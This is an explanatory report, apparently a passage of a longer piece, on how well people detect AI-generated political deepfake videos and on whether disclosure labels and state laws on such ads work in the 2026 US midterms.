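Suppose a viewer has a hit rate of 65% and a false alarm rate of 35%, which gives a d' of 0.385 − (−0.385), or about 0.77. If she sees 2,000 clips and 5% of them are fake, she catches 65 of the 100 fakes but also rejects 665 of the 1,900 genuine clips. Only about 9% of the clips she calls fake are actually fake (65 ÷ 730).

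Now suppose that news about deepfakes makes her more suspicious but no better at telling real videos from fakes. If she catches 80% of the fakes and her d' is still 0.77, her false alarm rate rises to about 53%.

| Illustrative viewer | Fakes caught, out of 100 | Genuine clips called fake, out of 1,900 | Share of her "fake" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 | 665 | 9% |
| More suspicious | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% |

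A researcher who counted only the fakes a viewer caught would think the viewer had improved, even though she now rejects more than half of genuine recordings.

Many studies report only accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. They usually show equal numbers of fake and genuine clips, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy in such a test doesn't carry over to television, where fakes are much rarer. In the example above, a viewer who called everything genuine would be 95% accurate but miss every fake.

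### Political speeches, before the current generators

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments with 2,215 people for *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, which they later extended with newer fakes. In the first experiment, 501 people judged 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, knowing that half were fabricated. They were right 57% of the time when they read a transcript, 64% when they watched silent video, 81% when they heard audio and 86% when they watched video with sound. The way a politician spoke helped people much more than the words did.

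The team then remade the fakes with 2023 software and showed them to 302 new participants, this time without revealing how many were fake. People caught 83% of the fakes when a voice actor had supplied the president's voice, but only 72% when software had cloned it. They wrongly rejected 14% of the genuine presidential speeches, which gives a d' of about 1.7 for the cloned voices, far better than guessing.

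Among the genuine clips, people most often misjudged a hot-mic recording of Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev, then president of Russia. Hot-mic recordings often look and sound odd because nobody planned them. They are also recordings that a politician might want to disown.

Whether people can detect a fake video is a separate question from whether they believe the story it tells. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, ran two randomised experiments with professionally produced deepfakes. More than 40% of a representative sample believed in the invented scandals, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. But people believed the same scandals about as often when they read them as headlines or heard them as audio, so a voter can miss a deepfake and be no more misled than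 if she had read the same lie.

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of which was titled *As good as chance*, pooled the results of 56 papers. According to a summary on the blog of the company Ceartas, the review covered 86,155 participants, who were 55% accurate overall and 57% accurate on video. Ceartas also reports 25% accuracy on high-quality video fakes, but that figure seems to come from a single older experiment, not the pooled data.

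An average of 55% hides large differences between media. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested about 2,200 people on still pictures of faces and about 1,900 on short videos of someone talking. According to Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, people did no better than chance on the stills but were right 63% of the time on the videos. A review that pools stills and videos will understate people's accuracy on video, and it can't cover generators released after it was finished.

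### Tests with current generators

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the test whose clips most resemble 2026 campaign deepfakes. Every clip shows one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. The fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, caught 52.6% of these fakes and mistook 24% of the genuine clips for fakes. Their d' was therefore about 0.77, the same as the illustrative viewer's, but they were more inclined than that viewer to answer "real".

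In the same sessions, the volunteers judged clips from two other deepfake collections, made mainly by swapping or animating faces. They identified 74.5% of the fakes in one and 69.8% in the other, with similar false alarm rates. Since the same people judged all three sets, the lower score on the new fakes is probably due to the fakes rather than to differences between viewers. But seeing the sets together may have made the new fakes more convincing, because viewers who had just seen crude fakes could have expected all fakes to look crude.

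Detection rates varied widely across the seven generators. Viewers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 but only 47.5% of those from Google's Veo 3.1. They did worst on clips that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, had made by animating the first frame of a genuine video. They called 25.2% of those fake, almost exactly the same rate as for genuine clips, so they were effectively guessing. This matters for campaign ads because a campaign has plenty of genuine photographs of an opponent to animate and can run an open-source model on its own computers, where a company's ban on imitating politicians is hard to enforce.

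An earlier experiment found the opposite pattern. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them AI-generated. People caught 79% of the clips that an older model from Lightricks, the developer of LTX 2.3, had animated from a still image, but only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from a written description. The two studies used different scenes and viewers, so they can't prove that animated photographs became harder to spot within a year. But they show how quickly advice such as "animated photos look wrong" can become outdated.

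Sarfraz and colleagues also conclude that viewers were biased towards assuming clips were synthetic, but their averages don't support this. Viewers labelled about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the genuine ones synthetic. That is about 47% of all clips, when 50% were actually synthetic. The conclusion fits only the genuine nature footage, about half of which viewers mistook for AI.

The best sample of the American public comes from *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Its 973 US adults, recruited with quotas for age, gender and race, each watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. People were right 62.5% of the time, with an average d' of 0.66 and no overall lean towards either answer. None of the clips was political, so the study measures how well people spot AI video in general, not AI video of candidates.

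Runway tested whether 1,043 people could tell videos made by its own Gen-4.5 model from real ones. In Runway's *The Turing Reel*, accuracy was 57.1%, and the company concluded that more than 90% of people could not reliably tell the difference. That overstates the result, because Runway counted people as successful only if they got at least 15 of 20 clips right. Someone who is right 65% of the time on average would reach 15 only about one time in four, so many of those who failed probably had some skill. Runway also has a commercial interest in showing that its videos look real. Its test does suggest that fake people are easier to spot than fake animals or architecture, since accuracy was 58–65% on faces, hands and actions but below 50% on animals and architecture.

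The table puts these results on one scale. The d' values are calculated from the two rates, except for the value from Xue and colleagues, which is the average of the participants' individual d' values.

| Study | Fakes in the test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues | Presidents with cloned voices, with sound | 72% | 14% | 1.66 |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking in public, silent | 53% | 24% | 0.77 |
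| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes, silent | 62% | 37% | 0.66 |
| Runway | People, animals and places | 56% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 clips made from text, silent | 43% | 36% | 0.18 |

Part of the drop in accuracy shown in the table probably comes from the missing sound rather than from better generators. In the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, people who watched silent video of the presidents were right only 64% of the time, about the same as Xue's participants, even though those fakes were years older. The presidents were also familiar, so a viewer who had heard Trump speak for hundreds of hours could compare a fake with memory, which is impossible with a person Veo invented.

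Viewers may not be able to rely on sound to spot fakes in future. In another of Groh's experiments, 206 people judged whether a voice belonged to a president or to an actor. They answered "actor" for 55% of the clips when they heard only the voice, but for 45% when the voice accompanied genuine footage of the president. The footage made people trust the voice more, and synthetic video has become much more convincing since then.

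Ads also contain scenes without a speaker, such as crowds at the border or burning streets. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made fakes from the first frames of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers identified 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones, including 40.7% of those from Seedance 2.0. Five reviewers judged each clip, and in 633 cases all five called it real.

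Asking others is of limited help when most people miss a fake. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, a 2026 study, collected ten judgments on each of 96 videos and found that combining the judgments made the results more stable but could not identify the fakes that most people had missed.

People have scored better in some newer tests. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people were right 75.3% of the time. They did best on videos with an obvious change of style and struggled when software had altered only part of a genuine video. Viewers in *SynthForensics* (2026) also had more trouble with partial changes. They flagged about 39% of its fully synthetic clips but only 13% of clips from an older collection in which software had altered faces in genuine footage. Synthetic shots mixed into a real speech, like those the Loudoun County Republicans added to Abigail Spanberger's, may therefore be harder to detect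 than a fully generated scene.

### Who does better

Older people did worse in several of these studies. Xue's older participants were less accurate than younger ones but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower. In an experiment by Groh and colleagues that did not mention fakes in advance, people in their thirties voiced suspicion of 43% of the deepfakes, while people aged 60 and over did so for 20%. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and each age group was small because the experiment had only 200 participants. Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who worked on *Is this real?*, told The Washington Times (2026) that older adults face particular challenges with realistic AI media. The newspaper had asked about the ad depicting a romance between Thomas Massie and two Democrats. Massie feared the ad would mislead older voters.

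Older Americans also vote at higher rates, especially in midterms. A sample that matches the adult population, like Xue's, may slightly overstate voters' skill at spotting synthetic video.

Party differences are less clear. Republicans in Xue's study were less accurate than Democrats but rated their own ability about as highly. The clips showed subjects such as cooking and glaciers, so loyalty to a candidate can't explain the gap. Republicans are older on average, which may explain some of it. But KSL reports that no political or demographic group in the Utah Valley University experiment stood out as able to spot the deepfakes.

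Barari and colleagues found that partisanship affected whether people recognised authentic political videos more than whether they recognised fabricated ones. In signal detection terms, party loyalty seems mainly to change the false alarm rate, which is how often people judge real footage to be fake. A voter may be no worse than anyone else at spotting a deepfake of her own senator but much more likely to dismiss a genuine recording that embarrasses him.

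People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they detect synthetic video. In a November 2025 survey by Verasight, 71% of Americans had at least some confidence that they could recognise AI video. Xue's participants predicted their average score almost perfectly, but only because the least accurate quarter overestimated their scores while the most accurate quarter underestimated theirs. The least accurate expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate expected 64% and got 82%. Overconfident participants were also more inclined to call videos human-made and to say they would share them.

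Careful thinking helps a little. Groh's participants also answered three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and each correct answer was associated with a 2.1-point gain in accuracy at judging speeches. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, a review of 40 studies, lists analytical thinking and familiarity with the subject among the factors that affect performance. Familiarity would favour voters who already know a candidate well. A Texan who had never heard James Talarico speak would have little to compare a synthetic version with.

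### Whether training works

The same review found mixed results from attempts to train people. In their meta-analysis *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection, so people still misjudged more than a third of the faces. They caution that this result may have limited practical relevance.

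Higher accuracy after training can also reflect greater suspicion rather than greater skill. Groh and colleagues describe an experiment on 94 people in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. The test used 25 deepfakes and only four genuine videos, so someone who answered "fake" every time would score 86% (25 ÷ 29). The training may have improved people's detection skills, but the accuracy figure can't establish that without separate results for the genuine videos, and four is too few to measure false alarms well.

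Practice improves detection mainly when people find out whether they were right. In Groh's first experiment, participants found out after each clip, and their accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per clip, or about four points over the whole test. In the second, they got no answers until the end, and their accuracy did not rise. Nobody tells voters watching television which shots were synthetic, so they may see dozens of AI ads without getting better at spotting them.

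Barari and colleagues found that broad political and digital literacy protected people better than short prompts did. This is plausible, since a voter who knows that Jon Ossoff is unlikely to boast that he has seen farms only on Instagram can doubt the clip without inspecting the footage. But people take years to acquire such knowledge, and a campaign can write a more plausible line.

### What suspicion does to false alarms

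Warning people about fakes can make them doubt genuine recordings too. In Groh's fifth experiment, 200 people watched, heard or read political speeches and wrote down whatever came to mind. Half first saw an obvious deepfake in which a man's face and glasses transform. Compared with the other half, this group voiced suspicion more often, by about 7.4 percentage points for fabricated speeches and 6.3 points for genuine ones. Only the increase for genuine speeches was statistically significant, though the increase for fakes came close. With those increases, people judging the 2,000 clips in the earlier illustration would catch about 7 more fakes and doubt about 120 more genuine recordings.

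Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, found a similar effect with current video generators. They showed some of their 100 participants videos clearly disclosed as AI-generated and showed the others human-made ones. Both groups then watched only human-made videos. Those who had seen the AI videos wrongly doubted the later ones more and were less confident in their judgments. The study can't show whether they would also have caught more fakes, because the later videos included none.

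Fakes that go unnoticed don't seem to make people suspicious. In another of Groh's experiments, 1,006 people judged 20 speeches without knowing how many were fabricated. Some people saw 4 fakes and others saw 16. The group that saw more fakes was less inclined to call a given speech fake. People probably don't expect four speeches in five to be fabricated, and the participants got no feedback that could have corrected them. If voters became more suspicious in 2026, the cause was probably the fakes they recognised and the news coverage, more than the number of fakes that aired.

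### From the test to the ad break

Even in the hardest test, viewers have an advantage over people watching an ad break, because the researcher has asked them to look for fakes. Groh's fifth experiment removed that advantage by showing people the same deepfakes with cloned voices as the second experiment, but asking only what came to mind. People voiced suspicion of 32% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the genuine videos. When asked directly, other participants caught 72% of the fakes with sound.

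Some participants who didn't mention that a clip was fake may have noticed but chosen to comment on the politics instead, so 32% could be too low. But participants had to write a response to each clip, so they were paying attention. Someone cooking dinner with the television on will probably notice less.

The Utah Valley researchers also kept the purpose of their experiment from participants at first. Participants stated how they would vote on a fictional initiative, watched either a real or a synthetic speaker discuss it, and then stated their vote again. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how much the two versions changed people's opinions. This suggests that few viewers dismissed the synthetic speaker, though it doesn't prove that the effects were equal. Utah Valley University says in *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic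 Political Content* (2026) that Americans "overwhelmingly fail to recognize" synthetic content.

Television ads differ from test clips in ways that could make synthetic video easier or harder to spot. Shykula's volunteers could replay each five-second clip up to ten times, while a viewer at home can't easily replay an ad. The researchers also removed any genuine video with on-screen text, which can cover mistakes, as in the NRSC's Talarico ad. But an ad has sound, usually lasts longer than five seconds and may air dozens of times, so a viewer gets more chances to notice something wrong.

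An ad also names its sponsor. Viewers who see Ken Paxton approve a message about Talarico know it comes from an opponent, and they may distrust it without wondering whether the video is synthetic. A detection test would count those viewers as fooled by the footage, even if they did not believe the claim. A sponsor's name can also reassure viewers if they assume a Senate candidate or a national party would not risk broadcasting a fabricated speech.

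Little evidence supports the claim that most voters can't spot cartoonish fake ads. In Groh's fifth experiment, 86.5% of responses to the man with the transforming face expressed suspicion, even though participants hadn't been asked about fakes. In the second, participants identified two Trump deepfakes as fake 97% of the time. Those deepfakes came from a collection that included satirical speeches. Neither experiment used a 2026 ad, but voters would probably not do much worse with the ad that shows Talarico singing in Julie Andrews's dress.

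People did better than chance in almost every test, and much better when the videos had sound and showed familiar politicians, at least when the fakes were made with 2023 software. It is therefore too strong to say that voters can't recognize realistic AI ads even when they look carefully. But people caught only about half of the fakes made with the newest generators, and did no better than chance against the best of these. These figures are shares of answers, so they don't show what share of voters can spot a given ad.

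The evidence is better, though still indirect, if the claim means that most voters don't notice a realistic deepfake during ordinary viewing. Attentive people didn't remark on about two-thirds of Groh's deepfakes, which were easier to spot than the ones a campaign could make in 2026. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to show voters ads like the synthetic Ossoff one among ordinary commercials, without telling them the study's purpose, and ask afterwards what they had seen.

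## Whether labels and warnings help

A warning might help people spot a realistic deepfake they would otherwise miss during an ad break. But a disclosure label works only if the sponsor adds it and viewers notice and understand it.

### Which ads need a label

No federal law requires campaigns to label AI ads in general, so the rules depend on the state. *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), an article on the Kansas Press Association's website by University of Denver AI policy researcher Stefani Langehennig, describes these rules. In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Twenty-eight required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even if they were labeled. In August, Axios reported a count of 29 in *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) and noted that courts had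 struck down laws in California and Hawaii, which probably explains the difference.

Some of the deepfakes described earlier came from states without such a law. Georgia had none when Mike Collins released his deepfake of Jon Ossoff, and a bill there failed two months later, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a list of state legislation. Virginia's governor vetoed two bills in 2025, the year before the Loudoun County Republicans added synthetic clips to Abigail Spanberger's speech. AI ads also ran in Kansas and Missouri, in races from the Senate to a state House. Higginbotham (2026) reported in *No disclosure rules for AI ads in Kansas, Missouri* that neither state requires sponsors to tell voters when an ad uses AI.

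Even in states that have rules, many ads aren't covered. FiftyPlusOne notes that many of the laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election. The NRSC released its ad with a synthetic James Talarico almost eight months before the November vote. Many of the laws also apply only if the sponsor meant to harm a candidate, which is hard to prove.

Some states' warning requirements don't cover federal races. Louisiana's applies to AI ads about candidates for state or local office, but not to those about candidates for Congress. A sponsor who omits the warning can face up to two years in prison if the ad deceives voters or damages the candidate's reputation.

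States have rarely had to enforce these laws. By July, two years into Michigan's law, AI ads had led to only one campaign finance complaint in the state (Hermani, 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?*). In September, the Associated Press reported that state laws had not stopped sponsors from leaving out disclosures (Goldin, 2026, *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*).

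About seven in ten of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project found had no label, but many of those didn't legally need one where they ran. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that most of the labelling laws are too new for anyone to measure whether their penalties deter sponsors.

### What the wording tells viewers

Michigan requires a label saying that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows "speech or conduct that did not occur", while Florida requires one saying that the sponsor created the video "in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence".

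Viewers who read Florida's wording learn that some of the footage is synthetic, but not which part, so they could reasonably think that AI made only the background. Michigan's wording is more useful for an ad like Collins's because viewers learn that the event never happened.

But Michigan's wording could mislead people about the NRSC's ad. The label would be accurate because Talarico never read his old posts to a camera, but he did write them. A viewer told that the speech "did not occur" might conclude that the NRSC had invented the posts. Neither state's wording would help a viewer judge whether an ad had left out the context of a real quotation. Langehennig makes a similar point about Louisiana's warning, which discloses how a sponsor made the ad but not whether its accusations are true.

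A sponsor can also follow the rules by making the disclosure part of the ad's story. In June Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan, released an ad in which he drives a tractor towards Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who has fallen to the ground. The ad ends with an unusually full disclosure, in which a deepfake of the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, explains that Michigan law requires her to disclose the AI.

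### Free speech and satire

Federal judges have blocked several deepfake laws under the First Amendment, which protects much false speech. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to satisfy a test called strict scrutiny. It must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive method would work.

Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California applied this test in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he struck down AB 2839, the state's law on "materially deceptive" election content, because it reached much further than that interest required. The law penalised fakes that could harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and it allowed anyone who received a fake to sue. Mendez wrote that the state could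 instead target lies about when and where to vote, or pay for public education about AI. Earlier the same month, he had struck down another California law, which would have made social media platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Law, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025).

AB 2839 exempted satire only if the satirist labelled it. A parody often begins by sounding plausible, and a notice at the start gives the joke away. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, and the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Judge Mendez found that the law both censored speech and forced people to speak, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025).

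There is still a case for labelling satire. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that busy people scrolling quickly often mistake parody for real content, and that its makers are too often happy when they do. Oregon is facing this problem. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) reported in July that state officials were investigating a video by Jonathan Lockwood, a former congressional candidate who had depicted his rivals in a series of outlandish AI clips.

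Hawaii's law, Act 191, had the strictest label rules. The label had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest text in it. The sponsor also had to cite the original of any footage it had altered. Such a label would have been much harder to miss than the faint one on the NRSC's ad.

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, in a ruling quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). She objected that the law punished speakers for creating a mere risk of harm and left officials to decide how much risk was too much. She also thought Hawaii could teach people to recognise political deepfakes instead. The state's expert agreed that this would help but said it would cost more than a ban, and Park replied that a state can't restrict speech to save money. Experiments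 on training people to detect fakes have had mixed results, so education may be a weaker substitute than Park assumed.

California's law had an exemption for satire, and the judges in the California and Hawaii cases both found faults other than a missing exemption. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's alert, attributes both rulings to missing exemptions for satire, which is too narrow an explanation. A state that only added such an exemption would probably still lose.

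The most direct ruling on labels came in Montana seven weeks before the election. Montana allows deepfakes of candidates, but in the last 60 days of a campaign it requires a disclaimer on AI ads that depict a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or deceive a voter. A political committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates in its flyers, and three candidates complained to the state. The committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, then sued, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

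Judge Susan Watters ruled on 16 September that the law probably violates the First Amendment, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reported. Like Mendez, she accepted the state's interest in protecting elections but found the law too broad. Her preliminary order covered only Bartel and his committee, so other sponsors in Montana still had to use the label. But many of the 28 disclosure laws also apply only to ads that could hurt a candidate, so they could be at risk if other judges follow her reasoning.

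### Etzioni's consent rule

Etzioni proposes labeling AI ads that show people without their consent, or keeping those ads off the air. This rule would be easier to apply than many state laws, because a sponsor knows whether it has someone's permission and nobody would have to prove intent to deceive voters. It would cover both the invented Ossoff joke and the NRSC's reading of real posts. It would also treat friendly and hostile ads alike, which would avoid one of the faults that Mendez and Watters found. For example, a candidate who generated a flattering scene with a popular president would need either the president's permission or a label.

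The free-speech objection to Etzioni's rule is that politicians almost never agree to be mocked, so almost every AI parody of them would need a label, however obvious the joke. Hawaii's law applied only to media that a reasonable viewer would believe, a limit that Etzioni's short statement of his rule doesn't include. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, Clay Calvert welcomed the Hawaii decision as a victory for satire over an "overly broad government response". He would have at least as much reason to object to a consent rule with no exception for jokes.

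Private companies could adopt Etzioni's rule more easily than governments could, because the First Amendment doesn't restrain businesses. Most large social media platforms already have their own disclosure rules for political ads. Broadcast stations would find it harder, because federal law forbids them to censor ads that candidates place. A station could refuse an outside group's unlabelled deepfake but would generally have to air the same ad from a candidate's campaign.

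The rule would not cover some uses of AI that voters may care about. For example, a candidate could invent a cheering crowd or clone his own voice without needing anyone else's consent. Like the state laws, the rule also depends on viewers noticing the label.

### Whether viewers notice

In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and three colleagues tested the Michigan and Florida labels in an online experiment. Participants watched two ads, set in real districts, for invented county commission candidates. Each ad had Michigan's label, Florida's label or no label. The researchers also varied whether the candidate seemed to be a Republican, a Democrat or neither. Participants rated how appealing and trustworthy the candidates were and how accurate the ads seemed.

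Many participants didn't notice the labels, and the labels had only small effects on their ratings, Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). He thinks the effects were small partly because so many people missed the labels. For example, if a label lowers a candidate's rating by ten points among people who read it, but half the audience misses it, the average falls by only five. The effect on people who noticed the labels may have been larger than the average suggests. Ordinary viewers probably miss labels more often, since nobody asks them questions about the ad afterwards.

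People who noticed a label also didn't always understand it. Brennen's team asked participants what technology they thought had produced the ads. Those who saw Michigan's label mostly chose answers such as video editing, as did those who saw no label. Participants suspected AI only when the label named it. Yet Brennen thinks the word "manipulated" conveys a lot, and he said researchers didn't yet know how best to word a label. A sensible label might state both that AI made the video and that the event never happened, but his team didn't test that wording.

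Sponsors can also put the disclosure where few people will look. Spencer Pratt, a Republican television personality who ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026, shared a video that looked like an attack ad against him by the incumbent, Karen Bass, but was apparently an AI video from his own campaign. According to Washington Monthly, the video had no disclaimer, but Pratt added one in a reply to the post.

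### Whom a label hurts

In Brennen's experiment, labels hurt the candidates who used AI. They lowered people's ratings of candidates from their own party or from no party, but barely changed ratings of the other party's candidates, whom people already distrusted. Brennen had expected the opposite, but he came to think opposing candidates' ratings had little room to fall.

In Brennen's test of attack ads, participants rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label. Adding a label lowered the attacker's rating but didn't change the target's. Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* quotes Brennen as saying that participants then rated the target higher than the attacker on both trust and appeal.

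This gives sponsors a reason to avoid labels where the law allows, and may help explain why so many ads in 2026 had none. But the experiment used unknown candidates. Texas voters already had opinions about Ken Paxton and Talarico, so a small label in the corner would probably have changed their ratings of the candidates less.

A later study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants also found that labels make viewers distrustful. Researchers put AI disclaimers on real and fake videos, and viewers became more sceptical of the message even when the ad contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. FiftyPlusOne adds that people paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but were less receptive to them. The association represents people who make political ads and would have to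 add the labels, so it has an interest in showing that labels do harm. But its result is easier to believe because it agrees with Brennen's on the main point.

Research outside politics also suggests that labels make people doubt what they see, whether or not it is true. Langehennig's Kansas Press Association article describes a 2025 study in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images. Warning labels made them less likely to believe the claims in the posts, but labels that only identified an image as AI-generated did little to change how willing they were to share it. In another study she cites, people rated headlines as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, which could make them doubt accurate headlines too.

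Participants in Brennen's study preferred a rule that requires labels on every use of AI to the narrower rule most states have chosen, which covers only deceptive uses. The broad rule is also simpler and treats all sponsors alike. But it would put the same warning on a fabricated confession and on a truthful ad with an AI-generated sunrise, and viewers might distrust both. Viewers might also stop reading the labels as they became common.

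### What a missing label suggests

Labels on some ads could make the unlabelled ones seem real. The danger depends on how complete viewers think the labelling is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 ads contain a deepfake and that sponsors label 27 of them, about the share of AI ads with a label in the October count. An ad without a label then has a 7.5% chance of containing a deepfake (73 ÷ 973), only slightly below the 10% chance for all ads. A viewer who knew this would learn little from a missing label, but one who believed that the law required a label on every deepfake would wrongly put the chance close to zero.

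Voters in 2026 could easily assume that an ad without a label contained no AI. But the label could also be missing because the ad ran in a state without a law, because it concerned a federal race, or because the sponsor broke the rules, and few voters could tell which explanation applied. Candidates can also try to benefit from voters' distrust of AI by advertising that they haven't used it. Nithya Raman, a Democrat running against Pratt and Bass, ended one of her ads with the words "No AI was used in the making of this video."

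In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, however, seeing disclosed AI videos made people more suspicious of the unlabelled ones that followed, not more trusting. But the comparison group had seen no AI videos, so the suspicion may have come from seeing synthetic video rather than from the disclosure.

Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same mix of genuine and fake campaign ads, with some of the fakes labelled for only one group. If that group believed the remaining fakes more often than the other group did, the labels would be making unlabelled ads seem real. Labels could also affect people differently, with trusting viewers relying on them and suspicious viewers taking them as a reminder that anything might be fake.

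### Whether knowing undoes the effect

The philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that negative feelings about a public figure can persist even when a viewer notices the label, understands it and accepts that the scene never happened. For example, someone who watches an AI-generated senator sneer at farmers may correctly answer that the real senator never said it and still like him less.

Advertisers rely on a similar effect when they pair a product with a pleasant scene that everyone knows is staged. Political cartoonists can make a politician look ridiculous without deceiving anyone. If O'Connor is right, a label can correct what viewers believe about an ad but still leave much of the damage to its target in place.

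In Brennen's experiment, people who saw an attack ad with a label rated its target no higher than people who saw the same ad without one. If labels undid the effect of an attack, those ratings should have been higher. This result fits O'Connor's argument, but it has two other plausible explanations. Many participants missed the label, so it could not have changed their opinion of the target. Or the attack may never have hurt the target, so there was no damage to undo. Including people who had seen no attack ad would have helped separate these explanations.

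The image study that Langehennig describes shows that warnings can weaken belief in a false claim. That is useful, but it doesn't resolve O'Connor's concern, because someone can stop believing a claim and keep the feeling that came with it. Researchers would need to measure both belief and feeling, preferably some days after people watched a deepfake with a warning they had clearly read, because the feeling might fade before election day, or people might remember the scene and forget the warning.

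Labels may also direct some of the ill will toward the ad's sponsor, as they did in Brennen's experiment. The attacker could then lose more than the target, even if the label did nothing to restore the target's reputation. For a campaign, the important question is whether the ad hurts the target or the sponsor more among the voters it needs.

### Whether the ads change votes

Shortly before the election, David Schweidel, a marketing professor at Emory University, said that negative ads often resonate more with voters than other messages and can flip a race when the candidates are within a point or two (95.5 WSB, *AI-generated content and negative ads could sway close midterm races, expert says*, 2026). He also worried that false information from AI could affect close contests.

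Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study media and misinformation, think such fears are overblown. In *Generative AI and elections*, they write that political messages generally have small persuasive effects, partly because voters already face so many of them. They also warn against relying on what people say persuades them. Ads look much more powerful when studies ask people how persuasive they found a message than when they measure whether people's opinions changed, partly because people give higher ratings to messages they already agree with. Schweidel's remark that negative ads resonate is therefore weak evidence that they change votes.

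The two sides also differ on ads tailored to individual voters. Schweidel notes that campaigns can show different ads to people with different leanings. Simon and Altay cite research by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, who found that messages written by the AI model GPT-4 were persuasive but tailoring them to the reader made no statistically significant difference. That research used text from an older model, so the result may not apply to personalised video in 2026.

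A small effect can still decide a close election. If two million people vote and the winner leads by half a point, the margin is 10,000 votes. The result would flip if just over 5,000 of the winner's voters, about 0.25% of everyone who voted, switched to the other side. So Schweidel could be right that an ad can flip a close race even if Simon and Altay are right that ads hardly persuade anyone. But both sides run ads, and their effects partly cancel out.

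An experiment would need more than 600,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a 0.25-point change in how people vote. Brennen's experiment and others like it are far too small for that, so a finding of "no significant effect" can't rule out an effect large enough to change a very close result.

Brennen thinks ads have little influence on which candidate people choose but may affect turnout and fundraising, especially among a candidate's own supporters. Those supporters were the people whose ratings fell when his team labelled an ad. If a few thousand of them stayed home, their candidate could lose a close race.

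Pratt's defeat in Los Angeles is a popular counterexample. His supporters made AI videos that showed him as Batman and Bass as the Joker, and Pratt shared some of them. The videos drew millions of views and praise from prominent Republicans. But Bass and Raman were the two candidates who advanced from the June primary to the November election. Pratt had 26% of the vote when news organisations called the race, compared with 36% for the Republican-turned-Democrat Rick Caruso in the 2022 primary.

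Bill Scher wrote in Washington Monthly that the videos had hurt Pratt. The comparison with Caruso can't show that, because the two men ran in different years against different opponents. Caruso was a billionaire developer running for an open seat, while Pratt was a television personality challenging an incumbent. Nobody knows how many votes Pratt would have won without the videos. Scher accepts that one campaign is too little evidence for broad conclusions about AI ads.

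Unlike the ads that worry Schweidel, the videos were closer to comic books than to deepfakes, and few people would have taken them for real footage. Many of their viewers couldn't vote in Los Angeles. FiftyPlusOne suggests that such videos mainly spread among online influencers who already like the candidate, which can bring in money and followers without winning over local voters.

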